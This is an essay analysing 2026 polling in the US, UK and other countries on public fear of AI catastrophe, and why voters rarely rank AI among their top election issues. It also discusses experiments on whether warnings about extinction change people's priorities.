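People who oppose data centers mostly give local or environmental reasons. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life. One respondent warned of a catastrophe in which the region's water reserves would be drained. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid as voters' worries.

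Another sign is that people object more to a data center nearby than to data centers in general. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters on October 27–30, asked whether building new data centers was good or bad for the country, and 52% said bad while 26% said good. That 52% is 13 points below the share who opposed a local data center in the Massachusetts survey and 20 points below the share in Quinnipiac's. Someone who opposed data centers because AI might kill everyone would have no reason to mind distant ones less. The three polls differ in their samples and answer options, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most respondents also thought data centers were bad for the country even though the study described them as buildings for "storing and transmitting data", without mentioning AI.

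Opposition to data centers may reflect a broader unease about AI and the pace of change. At the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked the mood to a long-standing distrust of technology companies, which he said AI executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had made worse. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Voters can sign a petition against a nearby data center even if they have no way to influence an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

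If that is right, some votes against data centers were votes against AI, and a few may have come from people afraid of a catastrophe. Cygnal's poll fits the idea of a broader anger. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People resent health insurers for their prices and power, not as a threat to human survival, so the comparison suggests that voters see AI companies as another industry that profits at their expense.

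The local votes and the exit polls are thus mostly evidence about bills, land and water. The questions about AI itself are better evidence of concern about catastrophe. Cygnal's 1% and Pew's result of under 4% include everyone who named AI, whether because of jobs, children, deepfakes or anything else. Unless those polls missed a lot of people, the share of voters who put catastrophic AI risk first in 2026 was at most a few percent and quite possibly below 1%.

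In AP-NORC's poll, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. Some of them surely had catastrophe in mind as one of several reasons, but the survey didn't ask why they named AI, so their number could be anywhere from a small minority to most of the group. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If the two samples are comparable, at least 38% of adults had this concern but did not count AI among the most important issues in their vote.

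## Do people in other countries show the same pattern?

British opinion on AI looks much like American opinion. Most people are worried, most think AI is developing too fast, and very few name it among the country's important issues. A 2025 survey found that AI ranked similarly low in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In China, India and Japan, pollsters have measured general feelings about AI, but they don't seem to have run comparable polls on catastrophe.

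### Nervous countries and excited countries

The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 covers 32 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited than people in other countries.

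People in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others, which can create false differences between countries. But that habit would raise both reported nervousness and reported excitement about AI. People in English-speaking countries report more nervousness and less excitement, so a tendency to agree can't alone explain their answers.

Nervousness about AI doesn't measure fear of extinction, though. Ipsos reports that many Americans see AI as a risk to humanity, but majorities are also pessimistic about its effect on online disinformation and the job market, and any of these concerns could make people nervous. Americans were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, yet American workers were less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. National pessimism is therefore a poor guide even to whether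 people fear for their own jobs, and it can't show how many fear extinction. Excited people may fear it too, since they can look forward to new medicines and still think AI might escape human control.

### What Britons say about catastrophe

Just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, YouGov asked Britons about the top threats to human survival. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 17% named AI, up from 7% in February 2022, while 55% named nuclear war. American figures from August 2025 are almost the same, with 16% including robots or AI among the likely causes of extinction and 55% including nuclear war.

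AI was the only threat that more Britons named as a possible cause of human extinction than before, apparently because of news about AI. But the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

A more recent survey, *UK Compass*, asked 2,911 adults in December 2025 about 14 specific risks from AI. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the survey, and YouGov collected the data. Deepfakes ranked highest, with 51% extremely concerned, but at least a third were also extremely concerned about nuclear risk.

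The survey also compared how concerned people were about various outcomes with how likely they thought them. People were very concerned about biological weapons and control of nuclear weapons, but did not much expect either to happen. They also feared threats to children's safety more than they expected them. Those threats are close to everyday life, so remoteness alone does not seem to explain why people fear some outcomes more than they expect them. People both feared and expected the loss of personal privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs.

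General worry about AI also follows a different age pattern from fear of extinction. *UK Compass* found concern about the future of AI among 63% of people aged 18 to 24 and 78% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity was twice as common among adults under 30 as among those over 65. The two countries may differ, but people were probably thinking of different dangers when they answered the two questions.

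Britons and Americans have similar views on AI policy. In the same British survey, 65% said AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Two months later, Pew found 63% and 2% among Americans. Asked to choose between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, 85% of Britons chose laws and 10% chose guidelines. Yet 80% did not trust the government to control AI, including almost half who did not trust it at all. People who think the government would fail have less reason to make AI their top demand.

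The main British figures on superintelligence come from a survey commissioned by ControlAI, a campaign group with a stake in the result because the survey tested measures it supports. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes the survey, which YouGov conducted online with 2,344 UK adults in January 2025.

| Measure | Support among UK adults |
|---|---|
| Safety regime for AI development | 87% |
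| Ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Halt to the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Ban on AI that could improve itself recursively | 63% |
| Ban on AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

At least 13% of adults must have supported a halt to the quick development of superintelligence but not a ban on smarter-than-human AI. They may have objected to the speed rather than the technology. The British figure of 60% is close to the 58% of American voters who opposed building such AI in September 2026, although the British survey came well before that year's warnings. Both polls had sponsors who want tighter limits on advanced AI, so actual opposition may be lower in both countries.

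### Twentieth on Britain's list of issues

The Ipsos Issues Index is a good measure of salience in Britain. It regularly asks people to name the most important issue facing the country and then any other important issues. According to Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), interviewers ask these questions by telephone and sort the replies into categories. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) gives the results for 995 adults interviewed on August 5–11. Immigration came first with 42%, followed by the economy (32%), inflation (21%) and the National Health Service (20%). "AI / Technology" came twentieth with 3%, and 1% called it the most important issue.

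That 3% is 26 people, some of whom may have been talking about technology other than AI. Given sampling error, the true share could easily be 2% or 4%, but the error is too small to have hidden a large group of voters who think of AI first. The index came out before the alarming news of September 2026, so the share may have risen since.

Other threats to human survival also do badly in the index:

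| Threat | Named as a top threat to human survival, 2023 | Named as an important issue facing Britain, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 1% |
| Climate change | 38% | 13% (with pollution and the environment) |
| Pandemics | 29% | 0% |
| AI | 17% | 3% (with other technology) |

AI gets more mentions than nuclear war or pandemics relative to the number of people who see each as a threat to survival. Some people who fear nuclear war probably appear under defence and foreign affairs, which 11% named, and the two surveys are three years apart. Still, AI's low rank looks like part of a general pattern. Most people don't name a possible disaster as an issue facing the country today unless they can already see some of its effects, as they can with climate change.

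Some concern about AI may also be counted under other issues, as with the American voters who blame data centers for their bills. In June 2026, Britain's official statistics office surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over, and 54% selected employment as an important issue, up from 31% two years earlier (ONS, 2026). Almost half of those under 50 thought AI could put their own job at risk, so AI may account for some of the rise, though fear for jobs can't be used to measure fear of catastrophe.

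The ONS survey also found that worry about AI has grown a lot, but the public's main concerns have not changed. The share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026, and the share who said they didn't know fell from 10% to 5%. The cost of living, the health service and the economy remained the top three issues, at 88%, 78% and 70%. They were still the top three after September's warnings, at 90%, 79% and 71% in a later ONS (2026) survey from October 7 to November 1. AI is not among the eight issues with figures in the June bulletin, but respondents may not have had it as an option.

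*UK Compass* makes a much bolder claim about salience, that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". Its evidence is that people who have abandoned the governing Labour Party are more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. This evidence is weak, because people who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about most things, including AI. The report acknowledges that AI is not the only cause. Only 1% of Britons call AI or technology the most important issue, so AI is unlikely to be a major cause unless voters blame it for problems they describe in other terms.

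### Two international surveys that seem to disagree

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to take action on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In this survey too, then, people had little confidence in AI but ranked other problems above it.

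The Seismic Foundation had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. It announced in its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), that the public was "ready to mobilize", and a high rank for AI would have helped that message. But a low rank suits the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They call the ranking unprompted but also describe it as a list of problems, so it is unclear how far respondents had to think of AI for themselves.

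In the same survey, women and people with lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. But in the British Issues Index, people in professional and managerial households mentioned AI most often (5%). That 5% is only about a dozen people, so the result may be due to chance. It could also be real, since people with less money could plausibly worry more about AI and still have more urgent problems to name.

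A Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries appears to contradict these findings. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. In the British index, by contrast, immigration got about 16 times as many mentions as AI.

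The results probably conflict mostly because the questions differed. Public First asked about the next five years, while Ipsos asks about issues facing Britain today. Someone who can't afford heating but expects AI to take over much of working life by 2030 could name energy bills to Ipsos and AI to Public First. Public First also let respondents choose several concerns, perhaps from a list. A pooled figure for 15 countries may also hide large differences, because immigration matters far more to voters in some countries than in others.

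The Public First result still suggests that people outside the United States give AI more than slight attention. The share in that poll is about the same as the 35% of American adults who told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, though "AI development" can mean job losses as easily as losing control of AI.

### China, India, Japan and the limits of comparison

Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They also warn against applying findings from North America and Europe to other regions, and call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys on AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries on six continents, but it measures awareness of AI, concern or excitement about its use, and trust in governments to regulate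 it. To compare the gap between fear and priority across countries, pollsters would need to ask the same people in each country about both catastrophe and national issues.

Translated poll questions might not mean the same thing as the originals. German has separate words for the two senses of "humanity", *Menschheit* for the species and *Menschlichkeit* for humane qualities, so a translator of "AI will destroy humanity" would have to choose one. A German poll that used *Menschheit* could produce a lower figure than an American one only because its question ruled out the second sense. The nearest equivalents of "concerned" and "nervous" in other languages may also be stronger or milder than the English words.

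Online panels can also skew results, particularly in countries where many people rarely go online. In *UK Compass*, 30% of people in large urban areas were excited about AI, compared with 14% in rural areas, and people who had used AI tools were nearly three times as likely to be excited as those who hadn't. If an online panel in India recruits mostly city dwellers who use AI, it will exaggerate the country's enthusiasm, and weighting by age and sex would not fix this. So some of the difference between excited and nervous countries may come from who answers, although nobody can tell how much from the totals alone.

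People in some countries also tend to choose the middle of an answer scale, while people in others tend to choose the ends. Where the government promotes AI heavily, people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger. Comparing several issues within one country avoids part of this problem, because the same people judge all of them. AI's twentieth place in Britain is therefore more reliable than any claim that Britons fear AI more than the Japanese do.

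## Is the gap in what people believe or in what they put first?

The gap is mostly in what people put first. In one poll, voters who thought AI likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI among their top issues. But many of them probably don't hold that belief firmly, which explains part of the gap too.

### The same voters, asked both questions

A poll has to ask the same people both questions to show whether those who fear AI are also those who rank it low. The online magazine The Argument did this with 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without listing AI. That leaves about 2% who did both and about 4% who listed AI without thinking extinction likely.

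| | Listed AI in their top two issues | Did not list AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, 2 in 27 (roughly 7%) ranked AI near the top, compared with 4 in 73 (between 5% and 6%) of everyone else. The difference was only about two percentage points.

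These percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which matters a lot when the result depends on the difference between 27 and 25. The true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3% of voters. At the low end, about 4% of believers and 7% of other voters would have listed AI, making believers about half as likely to list it. At the high end, the figures would be 11% and 4%, making believers nearly three times as likely. Only about 60 people in the sample both expected extinction and listed AI, so even with exact percentages the two-point difference would have a margin of error of about two points, and weighting would widen it.

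Still, even with the most favorable rounding, 89% of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. If every voter were persuaded that extinction was likely, and the new believers ranked AI the way existing ones do, the share listing AI would rise from 6% to about 7%, or to 11% at most. New believers might behave differently, because whatever persuaded them could also give them a reason to act.

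Jain's headline that the 25% "don't care" goes too far, because voters could list only two issues and AI may have been third for some of them. The poll also came three months before the warnings of September 2026, so the belief may be more common now and AI may rank higher.

A bigger difficulty is that the 27% would also have listed AI about as often as everyone else if they had picked their answers at random. The poll therefore doesn't show whether these voters sincerely expect extinction but rank it low, or have no real view about extinction.

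The truth is probably a mixture. Suppose that 5% of voters firmly expect extinction, while the other 22% said "likely" without much thought and list AI as often as nonbelievers do. The casual group would then account for about 1.2 points of the 2% overlap. The remaining 0.8 points would mean that about 16% of firm believers listed AI, three times the rate among nonbelievers. Firm belief would then matter a good deal, but about five in six firm believers would still have left AI out.

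### What "AI" covers on a list of issues

Issue lists usually have a single entry for AI, so most of the 4% who listed it without expecting extinction were presumably thinking of harms such as layoffs or deepfakes. Some of the 2% who did expect extinction may have had those harms in mind too. The share of voters who listed AI because of extinction was therefore probably below 2%, though a few people may consider extinction a top issue even if they think it unlikely.

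The low rank also applies to harms that people find easy to imagine, such as unemployment. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 18% expected an increase and 17% no effect. If those adults resembled The Argument's voters, at most 9% of the people who expected job losses could have listed AI among their top two issues. This is a problem for any explanation that depends on extinction being especially hard to take seriously.

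Polls may also count some fear of AI as concern about "the economy", and not only among voters who blame data centers for their bills. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found voters concerned about losing jobs to AI even if they didn't see it as an immediate threat. A voter with that concern might easily answer "jobs" or "the economy" when asked for a top issue. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, similarly told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" in American politics.

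It is hard to say how many voters this involves. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose's survey for leading questions and false choices designed to test Democratic messages, so the survey is a doubtful guide. ITIF accepts that the underlying economic anxiety is real. But few of the voters whose concern about AI is counted under "the economy" are likely to have extinction in mind.

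### Three explanations and what each predicts

If AI ranks low even among people who say it will probably end humanity, there are three likely explanations. All three can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What believers should tell pollsters | What should raise AI's rank |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is shallow, or extinction seems improbable or distant | Low probabilities, late dates and little worry | Signs that the danger is real and near |
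| The belief is sincere, but prices, health care and war crowd it out | Real worry about AI, but more pressing worries about other things | Relief from the other problems |
| The belief is sincere, but has no political outlet | Little trust in the government to act, and no idea which party would be better | A party or a law that offers a remedy |

Campaigners need better evidence of the danger if the public's belief in it is weak, but more evidence might only make voters feel helpless if they see no way to act on their concern.

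### How firm the belief is, and how soon people expect the worst

Many poll respondents evidently use "likely" to mean something closer to "possible". In YouGov's 2023 poll on nine causes of extinction, 70% called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 62% said the same of an act of God, so at least 32% must have said both. But humanity can end only once, so two unrelated causes can't each have a better than even chance of ending it. The Argument's 27% probably includes people who used the word the same way.

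But people who call extinction unlikely may not mean that the chance is negligible. Rethink Priorities' *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that 66% of the public chose "not at all likely" in the group's first survey of 2023. Yet in the second survey, the median estimate was a 15% chance by 2100, and few people put it at zero. The later question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a 15% chance of extinction is very high by the standards of other policy questions, so these results give little support to the idea that people think extinction is too improbable to matter.

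Distance in time is a better explanation. Among respondents to Rethink Priorities' first survey who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years, about six in ten did not think it that likely within ten. The percentage answers also fit this explanation. If the risk were constant from year to year, a 15% chance by 2100 would come to about 0.2% a year, or 0.4% over a two-year House term. A voter who thinks about the next two years could reasonably find that small compared with a rent increase that is certain to come. What Congress does in those two years may also affect the risk in later decades, but voters may overlook this.

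Jain also argues that the danger seems distant and theoretical to voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. His example is abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. For AI, the equivalent would have to be a disaster short of extinction, since voters could react only to one they survived.

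By late September 2026, 38% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only 6% had put AI in their top two in June. Unless that share had grown several times over by September, most of the very concerned didn't rank AI that high. If they meant what they told the pollster, shallow belief can't explain why.

Other answers from that autumn look more casual. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that views of AI improved between September and early October, from 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable to 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable. AI company leaders had just called for a slowdown amid warnings of disaster. One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, was unfamiliar to 83% of respondents, although the same share said they were hearing news about AI. People can fear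 a technology without knowing who runs the companies, but if most of the public had seen the warnings as describing a threat to their lives, AI should not have become more popular within weeks.

Young adults can be both fearful and hopeful about AI. In 2023, they were far more concerned than older people about AI ending humanity. But in Blue Rose's survey of March 2026, people aged 18 to 34 were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI's future (47% to 36%), while those 65 and over leaned slightly toward pessimism (41% optimistic, 44% pessimistic). Many young people seem to see extinction as one possibility among several, which would make their fear of it a weak guide to how they vote.

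### Whether other issues crowd AI out

Psychologists use the term "attitude importance" for how much a person cares about an issue, as opposed to what they think about it. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, found that people's views on a policy affected their choice of presidential candidate more when they considered the policy personally important. Two voters can therefore have the same opinion when only one will vote based on it. Boninger, Krosnick and Berent (1995), in *Origins of Attitude Importance*, traced importance to a person's own interests, the groups they identify with, and their values.

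Self-interest should make people worry about extinction, since it would kill them too, but the threat is to all eight billion people. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks belongs to a smaller threatened group, with colleagues and perhaps a union to remind him of the danger. There is a small sign in The Argument's polling that personal stakes affect opinions about AI in general. *Americans want artisanal code* reports that people aged 18 to 29 were on average 9.5 points more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to support banning AI from replacing workers in a given profession. The magazine suggests this is because people early in their careers have more at stake.

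Prices affect nearly everyone every week, and they dominate the rankings. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June to name the most important political issue in a few words, 34% named the economy, 12% politics, and 8% each immigration, social issues and Donald Trump. AI did not get its own category, and the entire "other" category was only 6%. Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*, reports that the share of adults who consider health care affordability a very big problem rose over the previous year.

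But the economy alone can't be why AI ranks low. If prices stopped rising and the 34% who named the economy switched to other issues in the same proportions as everybody else, every other issue's share would grow by about half, so an issue at 2% would rise to 3%. To rank high, AI would also have to overtake immigration, health care and war, which most voters evidently find more pressing.

According to a popular theory of crowding out, the "finite pool of worry", people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, applied the idea to climate change. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina who became less concerned about political risks as they became more concerned about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

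Later tests have mostly gone against the theory. In *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the pandemic, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

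Polls on technology fit the later results better. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Many people must have been worried about all four. Worry about AI also rose in Britain between 2024 and 2026 without making people less concerned about the cost of living.

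So people seem able to worry about AI and prices at once, but they can't give both their full attention, and some polls let them name only two issues. Carla, the invented home-care aide, would name housing costs and health care. Crowding out in this sense explains her answers without assuming that her fear of AI is fake. It also explains why people who expect AI to eliminate jobs don't name it, which is hard to account for with the other explanations. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any ranking after the fact. A proper test would need a period in which prices fell while news about AI stayed the same.

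### Whether worried voters have anywhere to turn

Most Americans doubt the government will handle AI well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of adults thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure AI is used appropriately. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

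These people don't seem to think AI is beyond anyone's control. Large majorities support safety standards for AI companies, which they would have less reason to do if they thought the standards useless. They appear to think a remedy exists but doubt that the federal government will provide it.

Voters also have trouble telling the parties apart on AI, though how much depends on the answer choices pollsters offer. In April, registered voters split almost evenly between the parties in a Fox News (2026) poll. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll that had Republicans slightly ahead. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 13 points.

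| Pollster | Date (2026) | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Did not pick a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena | September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator Research | October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Nearly everyone names a party when pressed, but around half decline to choose when given an easy way to do so, so many of the choices in the Fox News poll were probably guesses or party loyalty. Rothschild blames the politicians, whose positions on AI shift so often that voters can't tell what either party plans to do. President Trump wanted to build AI as fast as possible while some Republicans were more cautious, and Democrats had no common plan.

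Voters are more likely to pick a party on other issues than on AI, as the no-outlet explanation predicts. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 29% picked neither party on AI, compared with 14% on the cost of living, 10% on the economy and 9% on immigration. In Navigator Research's poll, the shares were 44% on AI, 26% on jobs and the economy, and 20% on immigration.

However, an issue can rank high even when voters see no obvious party to fix it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 22% picked neither party on corruption, the closest share to AI's, yet government ethics and reform came second only to the economy when Pew asked voters which issue candidates should talk about. The cost of living is a stronger counterexample. Beaumont and Sanders (2026), in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party*, report that few registered voters thought either party could solve important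 problems. On the cost of living, 38% preferred the Democrats and 27% the Republicans, so about a third named neither. Voters still put it near the top of their lists, because high prices hurt them even if nobody has a plan to lower them.

The lack of an outlet is therefore probably a secondary cause. It may do more to stop worried people from voting on AI than to stop them from calling it important. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but that preference can't affect a race in which both candidates support them or neither mentions them. To test the no-outlet explanation, pollsters could check whether believers who see a difference between the parties list AI as important much more often than believers who don't.

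### How far AI resembles climate change

Americans have long worried about climate change without making it a high priority. For years, surveys by Yale and George Mason universities have found that around seven in ten Americans think global warming is happening. *What the data says about Americans' views of climate change* (Tyson, Funk and Kennedy, 2023) reports that 69% of adults wanted the United States to take steps toward becoming carbon neutral by 2050, but only 37% called climate change a top priority for the president and Congress, placing it 17th out of 21 issues.

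Fear of extinction also makes little difference to how people rank climate change as an issue. In August 2025, 34% of adult citizens told YouGov that climate change was among the most likely causes of human extinction, about twice the share who picked AI. When Napolitan News Service asked voters an open-ended question about their top issue in June 2026, 1% named the climate. The two polls asked different people, but if the samples were alike, at most a few percent of those who feared extinction from climate change could have named it as their top issue.

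This weakens the idea that AI ranks low simply because belief in the danger is new. Americans have had decades to think about climate change, and many sincerely believe in it. It also weakens the idea that AI ranks low because worried voters have no outlet, since voters who care about the climate have had a party to vote for. With both issues, most people expect the worst to happen later, while rent and medical bills are due now.

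A party does seem to raise an issue's priority among its own supporters, though. In 2023, 59% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans called climate change a top priority, according to Tyson and colleagues. The partisan gap on AI is much smaller, at about 24 points in a September 2026 YouGov poll that asked whether its risks were very serious. If Democrats adopted AI safety as they did climate change, it could rise sharply in priority among their voters and fall among Republicans. YouGov's polling shows early signs of such a split, as concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

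The comparison fails in other ways too. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, but people can already see some effects of climate change, such as floods and wildfires, and many who call climate change a priority are thinking of those effects rather than extinction. Everyday harms from AI, such as job loss, can also raise its rank for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Gizmodo reports that AI was already a bigger election issue than climate change, guns or abortion in Blue Rose's polling, though Blue Rose's questions are a reason to treat that result with caution.

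The remedies differ as well. Cutting emissions affects how people drive and heat their homes, and would cost some of them money. Slowing the development of the most powerful AI systems would require less of most households today, although it might delay medicines they would want later. *The Origins and Consequences of Democratic Citizens' Policy Agendas* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2006) found that Americans judged global warming a more serious national problem when they were certain of their views and believed that people could do something about it. If people come to see an AI slowdown as practical, AI could rise in the rankings faster than climate change did.

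## Do warnings about extinction change what people put first?

Warnings about extinction make people think it somewhat more likely, but there is much less evidence that they make people give AI a higher priority. If warnings raise people's belief in the risk without changing their priorities, then disbelief isn't what keeps AI low on the list, and more warnings won't help much. That would count against what campaigners often assume, which is that people who grasp the danger will act on it.

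In The Argument's poll, voters who thought extinction was likely listed AI among their top two issues barely more often than other voters did. This suggests that warnings about extinction would do little to change people's priorities, but those voters had reached their view on their own and may differ from other people in many ways. An experiment avoids this problem by warning a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest.

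### Five headlines about existential risk

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments that bear most directly on this question. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tests some critics' complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024, and nobody took part twice. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

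Each study had four main groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms, and another read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different subjects in the same tone.

Participants then rated existential and immediate risks on up to three measures: how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem (the "capability" question), how likely the problem was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

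| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

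The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

The headlines raised belief in existential risk slightly. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to a little over a quarter of the group moving up one step on the five-point scale and nobody else changing. Hoes and Gilardi came to doubt the capability question because people might answer it with both likelihood and impact in mind. They split it into separate questions about likelihood and impact in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3, but all the effects they report on belief in existential risk come from the capability question. They measured these effects in the same survey that showed the headlines, so nobody knows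 how long they last.

All of these ratings measure what people believe, although the article often calls them "concern". They don't show how worried the participants were or what they would put first. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important participants found other social issues, and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers could show whether a warning changes priorities or behavior. The article doesn't report them, but the data are public, so another researcher could check.

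### Whether one fear drives out another

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, so people who read about extinction did not generally take those harms less seriously. If anything, they took them slightly more seriously. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one per category. Its estimate for the same question was slightly positive, with a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a true effect of −0.42 unlikely.

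The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong for results that Hoes and Gilardi call mixed, but the general idea holds up well. It also fits the research on climate change during the pandemic, when COVID took people's attention without reducing their worry about the climate. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion of the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

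People can worry about many things at once, but they can't put them all first. Legislators' time and research funders' budgets are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

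The experiments also mostly test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from everyday harms, as its critics fear. People who say the public underweights catastrophe have the opposite concern, that attention to jobs and deepfakes draws attention away from extinction. One group in each study read only about immediate harms, so Hoes and Gilardi have the data to check whether those headlines lowered belief in existential risk, but their article concentrates on the critics' concern.

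In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Someone who pictured everyone dying would surely rate that above job losses. Perhaps many participants gave a high rating to anything that sounded serious. If so, warnings that persuade people extinction is more likely will change their priorities less than they should, because people give extinction little more weight than much smaller harms.

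### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked more directly what would get people to act. On October 20–21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

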